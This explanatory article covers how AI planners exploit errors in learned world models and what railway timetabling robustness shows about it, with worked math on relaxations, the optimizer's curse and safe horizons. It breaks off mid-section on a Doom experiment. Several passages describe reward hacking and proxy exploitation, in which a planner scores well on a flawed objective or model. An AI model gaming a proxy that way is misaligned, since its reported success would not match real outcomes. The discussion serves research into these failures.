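# When AI planners exploit simplifications in their world models, and what railway timetabling shows about preventing it

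## Planning with a simplified model: basic terms

Many planning methods, in robotics as in railway operations, search for the best plan inside a model, a simplified description of how the world responds to actions, and only the plan that scores best is carried out. Every model leaves something out or gets something wrong, so a plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about that plan. A search that ranks plans by score alone treats both cases alike. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns behaviour from rewards, researchers call it model exploitation when optimization favours a plan because of the model's mistake. Railway planners face a related problem, since a single jammed door can disrupt a timetable that is optimal if every train runs exactly on time.

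Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, give a small case from AI. An agent has to get from its starting point to a place shown in a goal image, in an environment of two rooms with a wall between them and a door in the wall. A planner searches for a suitable series of movements using DINO-WM, a publicly released model that has learned from recorded data what follows from each movement. The model predicts that the final plan reaches the goal. When the researchers execute the plan, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall. Tian and colleagues call such a plan adversarial: the model predicts that it will reach its goal, and it fails when executed. They borrow the word from image recognition, where an optimizer can adjust a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labels it a tabby cat with near certainty. (The "reality" in this experiment is itself a computer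 program. That is common in the field, and it allows an exact comparison of prediction and outcome.)

### Planners, models and policies

A planner is a procedure that searches for the sequence of actions, or the policy, that scores best under a model. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a probability distribution over actions given the current state. When something goes wrong, a policy chooses the next action based on the state the system has actually reached, while a fixed sequence continues regardless.

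The model may be learned from data or written by people. A world model is an AI system's learned predictor of what follows from its actions. LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) has two parts. An encoder compresses a camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels into a short vector, and a predictor takes that vector and a block of five actions and predicts the vector for the next frame. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces an imagined future, or rollout, without new observations of the environment. A simulator is a model that people have written, such as a physics engine or a computer model of a rail network. Its errors are things its writers simplified or overlooked, so in principle someone can list them by reading the code, whereas nobody can list a world model's errors by reading its millions of learned parameters.

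To compare plans, a planner needs a score. In reinforcement learning each step yields a number called the reward, and the return is the sum of rewards along the way, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Because both the policy and the environment may involve chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, also called value. Planners that work towards a goal image often minimize a cost instead. In LeWorldModel, the cost is the squared distance between the vector predicted for the end of the plan and the vector of the goal image.

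The planning horizon is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A longer horizon lets it find plans whose benefits come late, but it takes more computing time, and prediction errors accumulate because each predicted state is the starting point for the next. The usual remedy is replanning, also called model predictive control, in which the planner executes only the start of the plan, observes the result, and plans again from there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the strictest version, which executes a single action before each new search. Maes and colleagues, by contrast, plan five blocks ahead, 25 actions in all, and execute all five blocks before searching again.

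### The cross-entropy method

Many planners in this literature use the cross-entropy method to search for plans. According to *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020), the method began as a technique for estimating the probabilities of rare events. It needs only one thing from the model, a score for each candidate plan.

1. Start with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) probability distribution over action sequences. It has a mean and a variance for every number in the plan, at first zero and one.
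2. Draw a batch of action sequences at random from this distribution.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute the cost of its predicted outcome.
4. Keep the sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites, and discard the rest.
5. Reset the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites, and return to step 2.

Suppose a plan is a single number, a steering angle, and 0.8 is the best angle according to the model. The first batch of samples is scattered around zero. If the planner keeps the best tenth, those elites lie roughly between 0.6 and 1.0. The planner then draws the second batch from a much narrower bell curve centred near 0.8, and after a few more rounds almost every sample is close to that value. A real plan has many such numbers, and the method narrows the range of all of them at once.

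Tian and colleagues use the standard settings of the released planners, which are 300 sequences per round, 30 elites and 30 rounds. One search therefore ranks 9,000 imagined futures without using the environment to correct any prediction. Some versions of the method return the best sample from the last elite set and others return the mean of the final distribution, according to *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025). The planners that Tian and colleagues study return the mean, which may not match any sequence sampled during the search. The method can also settle on a local optimum, a plan that the model scores higher than similar plans but not highest overall, and it becomes harder to apply as the number of possible actions grows.

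### A timetable as a plan

A railway timetable is also a plan, and its standard model is simpler to write down than a neural network. The model consists of events and activities. An event is the arrival or departure of a particular train at a particular station. An activity links two events and has a minimum duration: a train needs a certain time to drive to the next station and to let passengers on and off, and passengers need time to change trains. A further kind of activity, the headway, keeps two trains on the same track a safe distance apart. The planner assigns a time to every event. Goerigk and Schöbel (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Robustness Concepts for Timetabling*, state the task as a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

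$$\min \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(\pi_j - \pi_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_j - \pi_i \ge l_{ij} \ \text{for every activity } (i,j), \qquad \pi_i \ge 0.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the time of event $i$, $l_{ij}$ is the minimum duration of the activity from event $i$ to event $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the number of passengers who take part in it. The sum is the passengers' total planned travel time.

An example with two trains and one transfer shows how it works. Train 1 runs from A to B. Train 2 runs from C through B to D, and some passengers from train 1 change to it at B. The numbers are invented.

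| Activity | From event | To event | Minimum (minutes) | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train 1 drives from A to B | 1: departs A | 2: arrives B | 20 | 100 |
| Train 2 drives from C to B | 3: departs C | 4: arrives B | 15 | 80 |
| Train 2 stops at B | 4: arrives B | 5: departs B | 2 | 60 |
| Passengers change at B | 2: train 1 arrives | 5: train 2 departs | 4 | 40 |
| Train 2 drives from B to D | 5: departs B | 6: arrives D | 30 | 100 |

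The linear program is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ & 100(\pi_2-\pi_1) + 80(\pi_4-\pi_3) + 60(\pi_5-\pi_4) + 40(\pi_5-\pi_2) + 100(\pi_6-\pi_5)\\
\text{s.t. } & \pi_2-\pi_1 \ge 20,\quad \pi_4-\pi_3 \ge 15,\quad \pi_5-\pi_4 \ge 2,\\
& \pi_5-\pi_2 \ge 4,\quad \pi_6-\pi_5 \ge 30,\quad \pi_1,\dots,\pi_6 \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

If train 1 leaves A at 8:00, it reaches B at 8:20 in the best solution. Train 2 leaves C at 8:07, stops at B from 8:22 to 8:24 and arrives in D at 8:54. The total is 6,480 passenger-minutes, the lowest possible, because every activity takes exactly its minimum time. Any spare minute would add travel time, and nothing in the model makes it useful.

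Larger networks do end up with some spare time. If train 1 also continues beyond B and needs a two-minute stop there, and passengers need four minutes to change in each direction, the two stops at B must total at least eight minutes, although the trains need only four. But the connections determine where this spare time falls, and it may be far from the places where trains tend to run late.

Real timetabling models add to this basic model. Almost all European countries with dense, interconnected networks run cyclic timetables, which repeat every hour or two, according to *50 years of OR in railway timetabling and rolling stock planning* (Correia Duarte, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues, 2025). In a cyclic model, the planner assigns each event a minute within the cycle, and activities have a maximum as well as a minimum duration. Current work still builds on events and activities. For example,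 *Optimizing Travel Time and Regenerative Energy for Periodic Timetables* (2026) adds activities for energy use to the network of events and activities.

### Disturbance, slack and recovery

The solution above is a nominal timetable, meaning that the planner optimized it as if every process took exactly its planned time. Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues (2009) distinguish disturbances from delays in *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications*. A disturbance is an initial deviation from the plan that no other delay caused, such as a stop that lasts too long because a door has jammed. A delay is any difference between the planned and actual time of an event, whatever its cause. If a jammed door holds train 1 at A for three minutes, the train reaches B at 8:23, and its 40 transferring passengers need until 8:27 to change trains. Train 2 can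 leave without them, or it can wait and run three minutes late to D. If it waits, one disturbance has delayed two trains, which is called delay propagation.

Slack is spare time in the timetable that can absorb such deviations. *Cyclic Railway Timetabling* (Kroon, Dekker and Vromans, 2005) distinguishes two forms. A supplement is slack within the running or dwell time of one train. If the plan allows 22 minutes for the 20-minute run from A to B, the supplement is two minutes, and a late train can recover up to two minutes by running at full speed. A buffer is slack between two trains. If the second train follows five minutes behind the first on a track that requires a gap of only three, the buffer is two minutes. But slack can also lengthen journeys. The supplement between A and B adds 200 passenger-minutes to the plan every time the train runs, even on days when no door jams.

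Robustness is a plan's capacity to stay acceptable under disturbances or model error. Planners must choose how to measure it. In *A Survey on Robustness in Railway Planning*, Lusby, Larsen and Bull (2018) found no single clear definition in the railway literature. The many definitions share the idea that a robust plan still performs well over a wide range of actual values, even when these differ from the estimates used to make it.

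Recoverability is a different property. A plan is recoverable if it can be made feasible again by limited, specified means. Liebchen and colleagues require the planner to state in advance which disturbances count as likely and which repairs are permissible, for example only those that leave no train arriving more than a set number of minutes late. Without such limits, a dispatcher could compute a completely new timetable after every disturbance, and almost any plan would count as recoverable.

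### Why models leave things out

A model that included everything would be too slow to use for search. The cross-entropy planner above needs thousands of predicted futures for a single decision, so each prediction has to take little compute, and predicting a short vector takes far less than predicting a full image. But anything the encoder drops from the vector can't affect the choice of plan.

Railway planners simplify for similar reasons. Lusby and colleagues describe how planning is split into a sequence of problems, from designing the network and its lines, through the timetable, to rolling stock and crews, because each problem is generally too large to solve together with the others. Correia Duarte and colleagues explain that in a complex network, the timetable itself usually takes two steps. Planners first compute arrival and departure times for the whole network, using minimum headways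 to represent the infrastructure, and then check individual switches and signals at the larger stations. Some models also divide time into intervals. Short intervals make the problem very large and slow to solve, but long ones can produce timetables that are infeasible in practice. Passenger numbers are also approximate, since they usually come from aggregate tables of how many people want to travel between each pair of stations.

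Some of these simplifications distort a quantity, as when the model assumes an average running time. Others drop or loosen a real constraint, so the model permits plans that cannot be carried out in reality. Such a model is called a relaxation. A network timetable that ignores the switches at a station is a relaxation, and a world model that predicts a path to the goal where a wall stands is in effect one too.

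In all these cases the objective may be sound. Model exploitation occurs when the planner has the right objective, but wrong predictions make the model rank a worse plan above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it in roughly this way. Reward hacking, by contrast, comes from a wrong objective. For example, if a timetable counts as punctual whenever trains reach the larger stations on time, a planner can score well while trains reach small stations late, even though every prediction is correct. Neither term implies intent on the planner's part.

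## How optimization finds the errors in a model

A model can differ from reality in three ways that matter to a planner. It may omit a constraint and so permit plans that nobody can carry out. It may omit disturbances and so assume that nothing goes wrong. Or it may misestimate the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next, so that its predictions are off even on a normal day. The model behind the two-train timetable in the previous section could have all three errors. Station B may have only one platform, in which case train 2 can't arrive at 8:22 while train 1 is still there. A door may jam at A. The run from C to B may take 17 minutes on average rather than the assumed 15.

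Optimization affects these gaps differently. A search moves towards plans that break constraints missing from the model or that the model overrates, but it can't select the days on which a door jams.

### A missing constraint

Let $F$ be the set of plans that are feasible in reality and $F'$ the set that the model permits. A relaxation only drops or loosens constraints, so every plan in $F$ is also in $F'$. If $f(x)$ is the cost of plan $x$, then

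$$\min_{x \in F'} f(x) \;\le\; \min_{x \in F} f(x).$$

The search over $F'$ covers every plan in $F$ and some others, so the model's optimum looks at least as good as the best plan possible in reality. If it looks strictly better, it must break the missing constraint, because no plan in $F$ scores that well.

When the model only loosens a constraint, the optimum usually lies exactly on the loosened limit. Suppose that two trains really need a gap of at least 3 minutes, the model requires only 2, and a gap below 2 would save even more time if the model allowed it. In a linear program, the best plan then has a gap of exactly 2 minutes. If it had a gap of 2.5 instead, some faster plan with a gap below 2 would meet all the other constraints. A small step from the best plan towards that faster one would save time while keeping the gap above 2, so the model would allow a plan better than its optimum,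 which is a contradiction.

A planner that picks the gap at random, with every value between 2 and 12 minutes equally likely, breaks the real rule only when the gap is under 3 minutes, which happens 10% of the time. If every extra minute of gap adds travel time, a planner that minimizes travel time always picks 2 minutes and breaks the rule. In a network with 20 such pairs of trains, the random timetable breaks the rule twice on average and the optimized one breaks it 20 times.

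With these numbers, an ordinary accuracy test gives little warning. The model is right about feasibility for nine in ten randomly drawn gaps, but the optimizer ends up in the tenth where the model is wrong.

An error in the opposite direction does much less harm. If the model required a gap of 4 minutes when 3 were enough, the fastest timetable it allowed would use 4. Passengers would lose a minute, but the trains would run as planned.

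Relaxations are still useful if nobody executes their optimum unchecked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions admissible heuristics, estimates that never exceed the true remaining cost, as a good use of approximation. For example, a route planner can use the straight-line distance to the destination as a lower bound to discard roads that cannot be part of the shortest route, without proposing the straight line itself as a route. And if the optimum of a relaxation satisfies the missing constraint, then by the inequality above it is also the true optimum.

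### A missing disturbance

A nominal timetable assumes that doors never jam. Suppose a door jams at A on 5% of days and holds train 1 for three minutes. If the timetable has no slack, the train reaches B three minutes late. A two-minute supplement cuts that delay to one minute. The timetable affects how late the train arrives but not how often the door jams. In the headway example, by contrast, optimization raised the frequency of the failure itself from 10% to 100%.

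A disturbance $D$ is statistically independent of the plan $x$. The planner should minimize the expected cost $\mathbb{E}[f(x, D)]$ but instead minimizes $f(x, 0)$, the cost on a day without disturbances. Because disturbances don't depend on the plan, railway staff can use delay records from this year's timetable to estimate how often doors will jam under next year's. Records of past prediction errors are less useful for estimating an exploited error, because they cover plans that people have already executed, while the optimizer may pick a new plan precisely because the model is wrong about it.

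The independence is only approximate. For example, a timetable that crowds passengers onto one train will probably make that train's stops longer. Optimization also does harm here by removing slack wherever it can, which leaves a plan that is unusually sensitive to whatever goes wrong.

### Misestimated dynamics and the optimizer's curse

If the dynamics are wrong, the model scores some plans too high and others too low. Even when these errors average zero over all plans, the plan with the highest score is probably one that scored too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

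In the simplest case, $n$ plans all have a true value of zero, and the model's score for each is an independent error from a standard normal distribution. With three plans, the highest score averages about 0.85, which can be worked out by hand. Two independent standard normal numbers differ by $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$ on average. The range of three numbers, from smallest to largest, is half the sum of their three pairwise differences, so it averages $1.5 \times 1.13 \approx 1.69$. Because the distribution is symmetric around zero, the largest number is on average half of this range above zero.

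For larger $n$ the calculation needs an integral, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives as follows. The highest score lies below $v$ only if all $n$ scores do, and the probability of this is $\Phi(v)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, and its mean is

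$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v \; n\,\Phi(v)^{n-1}\,\varphi(v)\, dv,$$

with $\varphi$ the standard normal density.

| Number of equally good plans | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overrating grows without limit as the planner compares more candidates, but slowly. If the 9,000 candidates in a single cross-entropy search were equally good and their errors were independent, it would be about 3.8 standard deviations.

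The general result needs neither normal distributions nor independence. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The left inequality holds because $i'$ has the highest true value, and the right one because $i^*$ has the highest estimate. The errors do not affect which option is truly best, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the amount by which the winner is overrated, is therefore zero or positive on average.

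An overrated plan can still be the best one available. If all the plans are equally good, the one chosen is overrated on average, but no alternative would have been better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The original paper gave the overrating as 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation.) Overrating is thus greatest where options are hard to tell apart, as they often are near an optimum, where small changes to a plan barely affect its value.

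Correlated errors weaken this bias. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value, each of which the analyst overestimates or underestimates by the same fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75% of cases, and the analyst picks an overestimated option. If the errors always coincide, the winning estimate is too high only half the time and too low the other half, so the bias disappears. A model that overrates every plan by ten points still ranks the plans correctly, although the chosen plan will do worse than predicted.

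Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, apply the same reasoning to planners that search in visual world models. They write the predicted cost of an action sequence as its real cost plus an error, and let $\sigma$ measure how much the error varies across $N$ candidates. When the candidates differ little in reality and the errors are independent and Gaussian, the chosen sequence looks better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. On average, its real cost exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice this amount. If $\sigma$ is small compared with the difference between good and bad plans, the planner fails because the search never tried a good plan, and a larger search may help. If $\sigma$ is large, a larger search mostly finds plans whose costs the model underestimates even more.

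Jia and colleagues derive their formulas by assuming that the candidates are fixed before the model scores them. The cross-entropy method violates this assumption because it draws each round's samples near the highest-scoring candidates from the previous round. If a model error inflates a candidate's score in an early round, later rounds draw more samples near that candidate. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their formulas as predictions to test, not as guarantees.

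A related bound shows which errors matter. Let $J$ be the true value, $\hat J$ the model's estimate, $a^*$ the best plan and $\hat a$ the plan that the model ranks first. The loss from choosing $\hat a$ is

$$J(a^*) - J(\hat a) = \big[J(a^*) - \hat J(a^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(a^*) - \hat J(\hat a)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat a) - J(\hat a)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat a$ has the highest estimate. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the errors at the best plan and the chosen plan. This bound does not depend on the model's accuracy on the thousands of other candidates. *SAFER* (2026), which describes a planner for autonomous driving, uses such a bound to explain why maximization leads the planner to favour manoeuvres that its training data don't cover.

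This is one reason why a planner can choose badly even when its model tests well. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports an example, although the errors there are in a learned reward, not in the dynamics. A reward model trained on 500 preference labels for a drawer task reached an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its ranking of the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward.

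The same paper distinguishes two patterns that appear as the planner searches harder. In the drawer task with synthetic labels, the estimated return rose while the true return fell, which the paper attributes to states that the reward model systematically overrates. In other settings the estimate itself fell, because plans that scored well at first scored lower when the planner searched again from the next state. The paper attributes this second pattern to the optimizer's curse. Replanning tends to correct chance errors, but on its own it gives less protection against systematic errors, which persist from one search to the next.

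The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes selecting favourable errors from encountering an unfamiliar state. A robot that enters an unfamiliar state by accident may find conditions better or worse than its model predicted. When a search leads it there, it is probably because the prediction was too optimistic.

### When a model and reality rank policies in opposite orders

The optimizer's curse assumes random errors. A given world model has fixed errors, and one can ask whether some model could be imperfect and still never mislead a planner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* answers this question for a large class of problems. The paper considers two transition models, $T$ and $T'$, each of which gives the probabilities of the next state for every state and action. One can stand for reality and the other for the world model. The reward stays the same. Let $J_T(\pi)$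 be the value of policy $\pi$ under $T$. The two models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

Such a pair of policies is a value inversion, because the policy with the higher value in the model has the lower value in reality. The definition depends only on the order of policies, so a model with tiny errors can be exploitable, while one that halves the value of every policy is not, despite its large errors.

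A pair of models is not exploitable if either model is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies in the set the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. The paper's main theorem states that every other pair is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open subset. This condition means that, for at least one policy in the set, all sufficiently small variations of that policy are also in the set. It holds, for example, for the set of all policies that assign probabilities to actions based on the current state.

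The proof compares gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its value fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, $p$ and $q$. In reality, raising either by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the value. In the model, raising $q$ adds only 90% as much. The gradients are then $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0.9)$, which point in nearly the same direction. Raising $q$ by 0.100 and lowering $p$ by 0.095 changes the value by $0.100 - 0.095 = +0.005$ in reality and by $0.090 - 0.095 = -0.005$ in the model, so the old and new policies form a value inversion.

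The same construction works whenever the two gradients point in different directions, because some step then raises one value function and lowers the other. If the gradients are exactly opposed, any step that improves one value worsens the other. The only remaining case is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset.

Most of the proof shows that the two models must then be equivalent. A policy's value solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the gradients of such functions line up in one small region, they line up everywhere. The paper then shows that any two policies of equal real value are connected by a path along which the real value stays constant. The model's value also stays constant along this path. It therefore depends only on the real value and rises with it, so both values rank policies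 the same way.

The theorem still applies if the set contains only policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the optimum, however small that distance is. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies.

Model exploitation differs from reward hacking when the set of policies is finite. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking with the same pair of inequalities, but for two reward functions in one environment. In its example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth one point. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. The paper proves that for any finite set of policies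 and any true reward, some non-trivial proxy exists that is not equivalent to the true reward and still causes no inversion. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that the original proof needed.

No such guarantee holds for transition models. The proof doesn't carry over because the value of a policy is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, which also have to be non-negative and sum to one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample with two states. In each state, one action earns a point and the other earns nothing. The set contains three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so only in the first state. Whatever the transition probabilities, the policy that always takes the rewarded action ranks first, the one that takes it only in the first state ranks second, and the one that never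 takes it ranks last. Every model therefore ranks the policies correctly, so there is no safe model that ranks them differently.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because nobody could exploit any model in the counterexample. On a finite set of policies, a model is always safe if it misjudges the value of every policy by at most $B$ and any two policies of unequal value differ by more than $2B$, since no inversion can then occur. This condition is hard to meet in practice. There are finitely many timetables in whole minutes, but the second-best may be only a few passenger-minutes worse than the best. According to the paper, no general condition is yet known for when a finite set allows a model that ranks policies differently from reality without inverting any pair.

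The theorem guarantees that inversions exist, but not that a planner will encounter one. An inversion between two policies that the search never considers has no effect, and one between two nearly equal policies makes almost no difference, like the 0.005 in the example above. Whether a planner ends up with a badly overrated plan depends on the size and location of the errors and on the search. The choice of search method may matter less than one might expect. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a gradient-based planner exploits its model more than planners that draw random samples, and found no evidence that it does. With a horizon of ten steps, all the planners overestimated the return of their plans by similar amounts, from 2.05 to 2.19. The researchers had expected some overestimation from every planner, because all relied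 on a value estimate that was optimistic by design.

### A safe horizon

Since small inversions are nearly unavoidable, the practical question is how to rule out large ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if both inequalities in the definition hold by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. The paper then derives a planning horizon within which this cannot happen. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model error $\delta$ is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. In plain terms, it is the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place in a single step. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the sum of all the discount weights, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. No pair of policies is inverted by more than $\varepsilon$ as long as the effective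 horizon does not exceed

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this gives

$$H(1,\, 0.01) = \frac{2 + \sqrt{0 + 400}}{2} = \frac{2 + 20}{2} = 11.$$

The planner can look 11 steps ahead in this discounted sense, with $\gamma$ at most about 0.91. A policy can collect at most 11 points over that horizon, so the tolerance of one point is about 9% of the maximum. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly stricter rule: the horizon should stay below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which is 10 here. Because of the square root, doubling the horizon at the same tolerance requires cutting the model error to about a quarter. With an error of 0.0025, the first formula allows 21 steps.

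The proof rests on a bound by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulation lemma is a standard result that limits how far the value of one policy can differ between two models. Lobel and Parr track how much the two predicted distributions over states still overlap. If the model misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability at each step, the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. With $\delta = 0.01$ that is 90% after ten steps and 50% after 69. For a known reward and an effective horizon $h$, the value error is then at most

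$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}.$$

For $h = 11$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this is $11 - 11/1.1 = 1$, which equals the tolerance. An inversion by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions requires the two policies' value errors to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, which is impossible if neither error can exceed $\varepsilon$.

Older versions of the lemma add up the error at every step, as though the total misplaced probability could grow without limit. At $h = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, they allow an error of 9,990 points, although no policy can earn more than 1,000. The newer bound gives 909, which is still over 90% of that maximum.

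*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a small example showing that no formula based on $\delta$ alone can do better. The agent earns a point per step in one state and nothing in the other, which it can never leave. In the good state, one action keeps the agent there for certain, and the other has a 1% chance at each step of sending it to the bad state. The model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 points and the risky one 10. The model reverses these values, so an error of one percentage point per step puts the risky action a full point ahead.

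Most models do better than this worst case. The paper compares its bound with actual inversions for a few small examples at $\gamma = 0.9$. In one pair of models with $\delta = 0.81$, the largest inversion was 0.66, although the bound allowed 8.79. Another pair had a lower $\delta$ of 0.64, but its largest inversion was 4.35. The overall size of the error is therefore a poor guide to how much it distorts the ranking.

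The formula is also of little use when a model is completely wrong about even one transition. In the two-room experiment by Tian and colleagues, the agent can't pass through the wall, but the model predicts that it will. A confident prediction of something that never happens has a total variation distance of 1, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The safe horizon then shrinks to $1 + \varepsilon$, or two steps for a tolerance of 1. The same happens when a model lacks a constraint, as in a simulator that lets a train enter an occupied track.

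The exploitability theorem and the safe horizon also assume finitely many states and actions. Many world models predict continuous vectors, and the paper leaves the theory for these to future work. If such a model predicts a single next vector with certainty and is even slightly off, total variation counts the prediction as entirely wrong.

### Planning horizon and the amount of data

The advice to plan less far ahead when the model is poor is older than these theorems. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied planners that estimate a model from limited data and then follow the policy that is optimal in it. They distinguished the task's discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which determines how good a policy is, from the planner's discount factor, $\gamma$, which researchers usually lowered only to save computing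 time. They showed that lowering $\gamma$ can also produce better policies.

Their explanation is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit noise in its data. For a fixed reward, they counted the policies that could be optimal under at least one transition model. At $\gamma = 0$ only immediate reward matters, so errors in the predicted transitions have no effect and, barring ties, exactly one policy can be optimal. The number never falls as $\gamma$ rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and for a high enough $\gamma$ at least 256 of them can be optimal under some model. With a long horizon, errors in the estimated model can therefore make more policies look optimal.

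Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. With $n$ observations of each state and action, rewards up to $R_{\max}$, and $\Pi_\gamma$ as the set of policies that can win, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\eta$, no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\eta}}\,,$$

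where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the price of short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the price of trusting an estimated model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The number of possible winners appears in it under the square root of a logarithm, much as the number of candidates does in the optimizer's curse.

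The researchers tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. As they raised $\gamma$, the chosen policy performed steadily better in the estimated model, but in the true environment its performance first improved and then declined. The best $\gamma$ was well below 0.99 on average and increased with the amount of data. The pattern also held for a tree-search planner that had an accurate simulator but could draw only a limited number of samples from it. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

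Recent world models show a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of a trained system on four control tasks, and the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's standard horizon of six.

Planners can also fail over long distances because of the cost function rather than compounding model error. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner whose success rate fell from 94% to 26% when the researchers moved the goal from 25 to 100 steps away. They kept the world model and replaced the cost function with one that had learned how long it takes to get from one state to another. The success rate was then 98% at both distances. But the repair depended on an accurate model. With a different, publicly released model, whose predictions drifted further from real observations,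 the planner succeeded only 34% of the time using the learned cost function and 70% using a simpler one based on position.

Low one-step prediction error does not guarantee that a model will work well for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel in a two-room environment and found that, of three versions, the one with the lowest one-step error performed worst on distant goals. The researchers could not establish the cause because they had only three versions, which also differed in how many past frames they used. One explanation they consider plausible is that the more accurate model gives the optimizer a sharper cost landscape, which leads it to choose nearly maximal movements.

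## Plans that fail outside learned world models

A direct way to measure model exploitation is to run the same plan or policy in both the world model and the environment that the model imitates, then compare the scores. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early example in *World Models*, using a scene from the video game Doom. Recent experiments make the same comparison after every round of a search, which shows when a plan goes wrong and sometimes why.

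### A controller trained inside a model of a game

In the Take Cover scene, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute of play. The task counts as solved if the agent averages above 750 over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. An encoder compressed each frame to 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this model. They did this by testing many variants of the controller and moving towards those that survived longest.

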